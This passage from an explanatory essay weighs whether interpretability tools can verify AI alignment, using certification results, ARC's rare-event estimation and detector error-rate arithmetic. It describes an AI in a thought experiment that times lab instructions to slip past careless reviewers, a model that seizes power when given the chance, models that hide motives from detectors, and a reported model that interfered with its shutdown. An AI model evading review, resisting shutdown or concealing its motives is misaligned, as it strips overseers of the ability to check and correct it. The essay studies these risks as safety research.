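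In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis to GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. In the smaller model, they re-examined two of the Duplicate Token Heads from the name circuit, testing whether each head would still attend most to the same word if every number representing the input shifted slightly. At the smallest shift they tested, they could certify one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one sentence. At four times that shift, they could certify neither. Failing to certify a head doesn't prove that its attention would change, but Wang and colleagues had put both heads in the same class, and the original evidence didn't distinguish them in this way.

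By the team's calibration, the largest change these guarantees cover is about 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so none of them applies to a sentence with one word replaced. Verifying alignment would require guarantees that cover entirely new situations. Model size was also a problem. On GPT-2 Medium, which is about 200 times smaller than DeepMind's Chinchilla, the method took about 45 minutes per example and certified 41.1% of cases, although a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable.

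In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) found it easier to change the model than to verify it as it was. Starting from a network about the size of GPT-2 Small, Somani removed operations that are awkward to reason about and replaced some attention heads with short, readable programs. This produced a circuit with three connections that provably chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 fixed prompts. For a very similar task with brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads. Somani concluded that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify."

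In an experiment on a much smaller model, Somani replaced an attention head with a readable program and retrained the model. The model's behaviour recovered, but it had learned to bypass the program. Anyone who inspected the program would have understood a mechanism that the model no longer needed. Building a model from readable parts therefore also requires checking that the model uses them.

### Estimating catastrophes too rare to observe

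The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without waiting to observe one. Ordinary testing is poor at this. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, a test with a million random inputs will miss it 99.9% of the time.

ARC's method calculates how activations are distributed instead of running the model on examples. In a very simple case, a neuron receives inputs that follow a standard bell curve and replaces negative values with zero. A formula gives its average output directly:

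$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(Z)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40$$

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) analyze a whole network by starting with the distribution of its inputs and working forward one layer at a time. They track each neuron's average, how neurons vary together, and how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 330,000 weights), this method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer, which is what an auditor would want.

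But these networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes some progress on trained two-layer networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the wider plan "an ambitious bet", which seems fair.

All of this work also starts with an exactly defined property, such as whether a model outputs the largest number or the right quotation mark, but "no motive to act against its overseers" has no such definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists, as one ingredient of ARC's plan, a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, or how good the resulting state of the world is. Without something like this, there would be no exact statement about motives to prove, even with a proof method that worked on the largest models.

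### Deceiving without a deception component

A deceptive model may have no component that represents deception or hostile goals, because general skills, each harmless and useful by itself, can combine to produce a deceptive plan. Some researchers hope to avoid needing a complete explanation by looking only for such components, but that search could miss the deception.

One thought experiment imagines an AI trained to suppress any thought that resembles deception. It sends instructions to a biology laboratory and notices that long instructions cause long delays. The delays occur because people review the instructions, but the AI's training stops it from thinking about how to avoid review. So it translates the problem into an abstract diagram of points and connections, as it does with many hard problems. Using the diagram, it finds a schedule that shortens the delays. The schedule works because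 the reviewers check less carefully at certain times.

No single step here is deceptive, and developers couldn't stop the AI from looking at problems in new ways without severely limiting it. The way the laboratory works makes deceiving the reviewers useful to the AI, and a capable reasoner tends to discover useful facts about the world one way or another.

Charbel-Raphaël also quotes Hubinger's argument that a model that has never had a chance to seize power needn't have a plan for doing so, just as a factory-cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model may behave well because pleasing its overseers is a good general strategy, and still seize power if it gets the chance. Charbel-Raphaël adds that some of a system's thinking may happen outside the network. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, nobody can work out from the network alone what it will cook.

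These arguments are strong against searching for a "deception feature" and treating its absence as reassurance, but weaker against interpretability in general. In the thought experiment, the diagram contains a point for each reviewer and numbers for how carefully each one checks. Anyone who worked out what the points stood for would see that the AI was planning around people. The auditors would need a tool that could detect plans in whatever form the model represented them, which is much harder to build than a list of suspicious features but not obviously impossible.

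Vaintrob, in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, gives a more hopeful account of how this might work. Engineers can ignore small-scale details in many physical systems, as when they design a bridge without tracking the vibrations of its atoms. If neural networks are similar, deception would be a high-level behaviour, and only a few such behaviours might be active at each token. Checking them all could then take fairly little effort. Vaintrob considers this story plausible but doesn't claim that it is more likely than not.

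Even if that story is right, it doesn't cover Hubinger's case, in which nothing suspicious is active until an opportunity appears. Auditors would have to create a convincing opportunity, and models have become good at recognising tests. The auditing game is also inconclusive, because researchers had planted the hidden objective using documents that described it explicitly.

### Models with something to hide

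A tool's past success is good evidence only about cases similar to those it was tested on. None of the early demonstrations involved a model with a reason to conceal its motives, or one whose developers had trained it against the tool. Verification matters most for models that might have a reason to conceal their motives, so the demonstrations' success is weak evidence about how well the tools would work on those models.

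The argument requires only that a future model might scheme, even if no current model does, because verification is meant to rule that out. Developers can also accidentally train a model to hide a bad motive if they use a detector's output as a training signal, since the model can improve its score either by losing the motive or by making it harder to detect. Later work found that internal detectors can become less reliable when models are trained against them.

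Some critics claim that a sufficiently capable model could defeat any tool. Vaintrob accepts that this is possible in theory, because cryptography shows that a program can contain behaviour that no practical inspection would reveal. But training produces a particular kind of network, and there is no reason to expect it to produce the worst one imaginable. Similarly, no method can verify every possible piece of software, but engineers verify real programs, including versions of the Linux kernel.

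That answers the claim of impossibility, but tools for reading networks may still not become good enough before dangerous models arrive. Vaintrob considers this worry about timing the most serious of the objections. Developers can also reduce the pressure by keeping some detectors out of training. ARC instead plans to train models against its own estimates, so it calls for an estimator that is robust to this kind of pressure.

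### What a clean result is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the models a developer might produce are misaligned. A detector flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the aligned ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 sound models. Of the 860 models with a clean result, 5 are misaligned, so a clean result lowers the risk of misalignment from 10% to about 0.6%.

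Now suppose the detector performs as before on sound models but misses half of the misaligned ones, because they hide their motives or have motives of an unfamiliar kind. Of the 905 models with clean results, 50 are misaligned, a risk of about 5.5%. A developer who had tested the detector only on easy cases would still believe the risk was 0.6%.

Even a 0.6% risk may be too high for a model that could do irreversible harm. Lowering the risk after a clean result to 0.1% would require a detector that misses no more than about 0.9% of misaligned models. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to test the detector on about 350 different misaligned models without a miss, and the auditing game supplied only one. The 350 would also have to resemble misaligned models that might arise naturally, and nobody knows what those would look like.

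An audit's value also depends on what developers do after a bad result. In the audit that Olah once described, they would discard a dangerous model and train another. If their training method always produced misaligned models, a detector that missed one in 20 would pass one after 20 attempts on average. A long run of failures should make them suspect the method, but a detector that missed half of misaligned models would pass one after only two attempts on average.

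### Partial evidence and layers of defence

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that no method of checking an AI can provide certainty. Tests of behaviour cover only some situations, a model's written reasoning may leave out what matters, and models may detect either kind of check. Rejecting interpretability because it falls short of proof would hold it to a standard that other methods don't meet either.

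Nanda took this position in his interview with Wiblin. He no longer saw a realistic path to understanding models deeply and reliably, and he didn't think people should expect any field of safety research to make them confident that a model isn't deceptive. He still thought that finding deception with medium reliability would be extremely helpful. He wanted developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, which Wiblin compared to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

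The detector in the earlier calculation misses half of misaligned models, and a clean result from it leaves a 5.5% risk that the model is misaligned. If a second check has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, clean results from both lower the risk to about 3%. Four such checks would lower it to about 0.8%, though together they would also flag nearly a fifth of sound models. The main weakness of this idea is that the checks may make the same mistakes. If the second always gives the same verdict as the first, the risk stays at 5.5%.

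So the value of interpretability as one layer of checking depends on whether it catches models that other methods miss. There is good reason to think it sometimes would, since a model that controls its words perfectly may have less control over its activations. However, a model that recognises a test might behave well and also never form the plan that a detector is built to find, in which case the behavioural test and the detector would both fail.

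Simpler methods can also be enough. Nanda described a model that had interfered with attempts to shut it down. His team first read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about its instructions and was trying to finish its task. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting. They had planned to use more sophisticated interpretability methods but never needed them.

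The AI researcher Richard Ngo defended interpretability in a reply to Charbel-Raphaël's post, arguing that major breakthroughs open up uses nobody can foresee. A critic of DeepMind's change of strategy later made a similar argument. Ngo considered interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, although he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it. The possibility of unforeseen uses is a reason to do the research, but it isn't evidence that verification will be one of them.

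Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, commenting on the same post, suggested that if an AI caused a serious but survivable incident, interpretability might help show whether it had been deceiving people, exploiting a badly specified goal, or missing a relevant fact. Such investigations don't require a guarantee about everything in the model, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since worked on investigations of this kind.

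Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed the 2023 post claim by claim. He wrote that SAEs and the probes for sleeper agents had worked surprisingly well, and that "out of reach" now seemed a little too strong. His revised claim was that auditing for deception is currently much simpler without interpretability. He also pointed out that an SAE might not reveal all of a model's features, because one trained only on text that never triggers a sleeper agent's bad behaviour would not reveal a feature for that behaviour.

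In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei set Anthropic the more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). He argued that nobody can stop the progress of AI but people can steer it, and wrote that he was "very concerned" about deploying such systems without a better grasp of how they work.

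Even this target is well short of verification. A tool that caught 60% of problems would detect "most" of them, and the half-blind detector in the example above would come close to doing so. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet trust its own monitors as a primary line of defence. Amodei's goal is therefore closer to Nanda's more modest one than it sounds, because both would leave developers relying on other safeguards to catch what the tools missed.

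The case for using interpretability as one of several checks is a convincing reason to keep working on it, but it means giving up the claim that interpretability alone could verify alignment. To work out how much interpretability adds to the other checks, developers need to know how often it misses a misaligned model, how often it flags an aligned one, and how often it fails on the same models as the other checks. The early demonstrations didn't provide these rates, which can't be worked out from a readable feature or a striking change in a chatbot's conversation.
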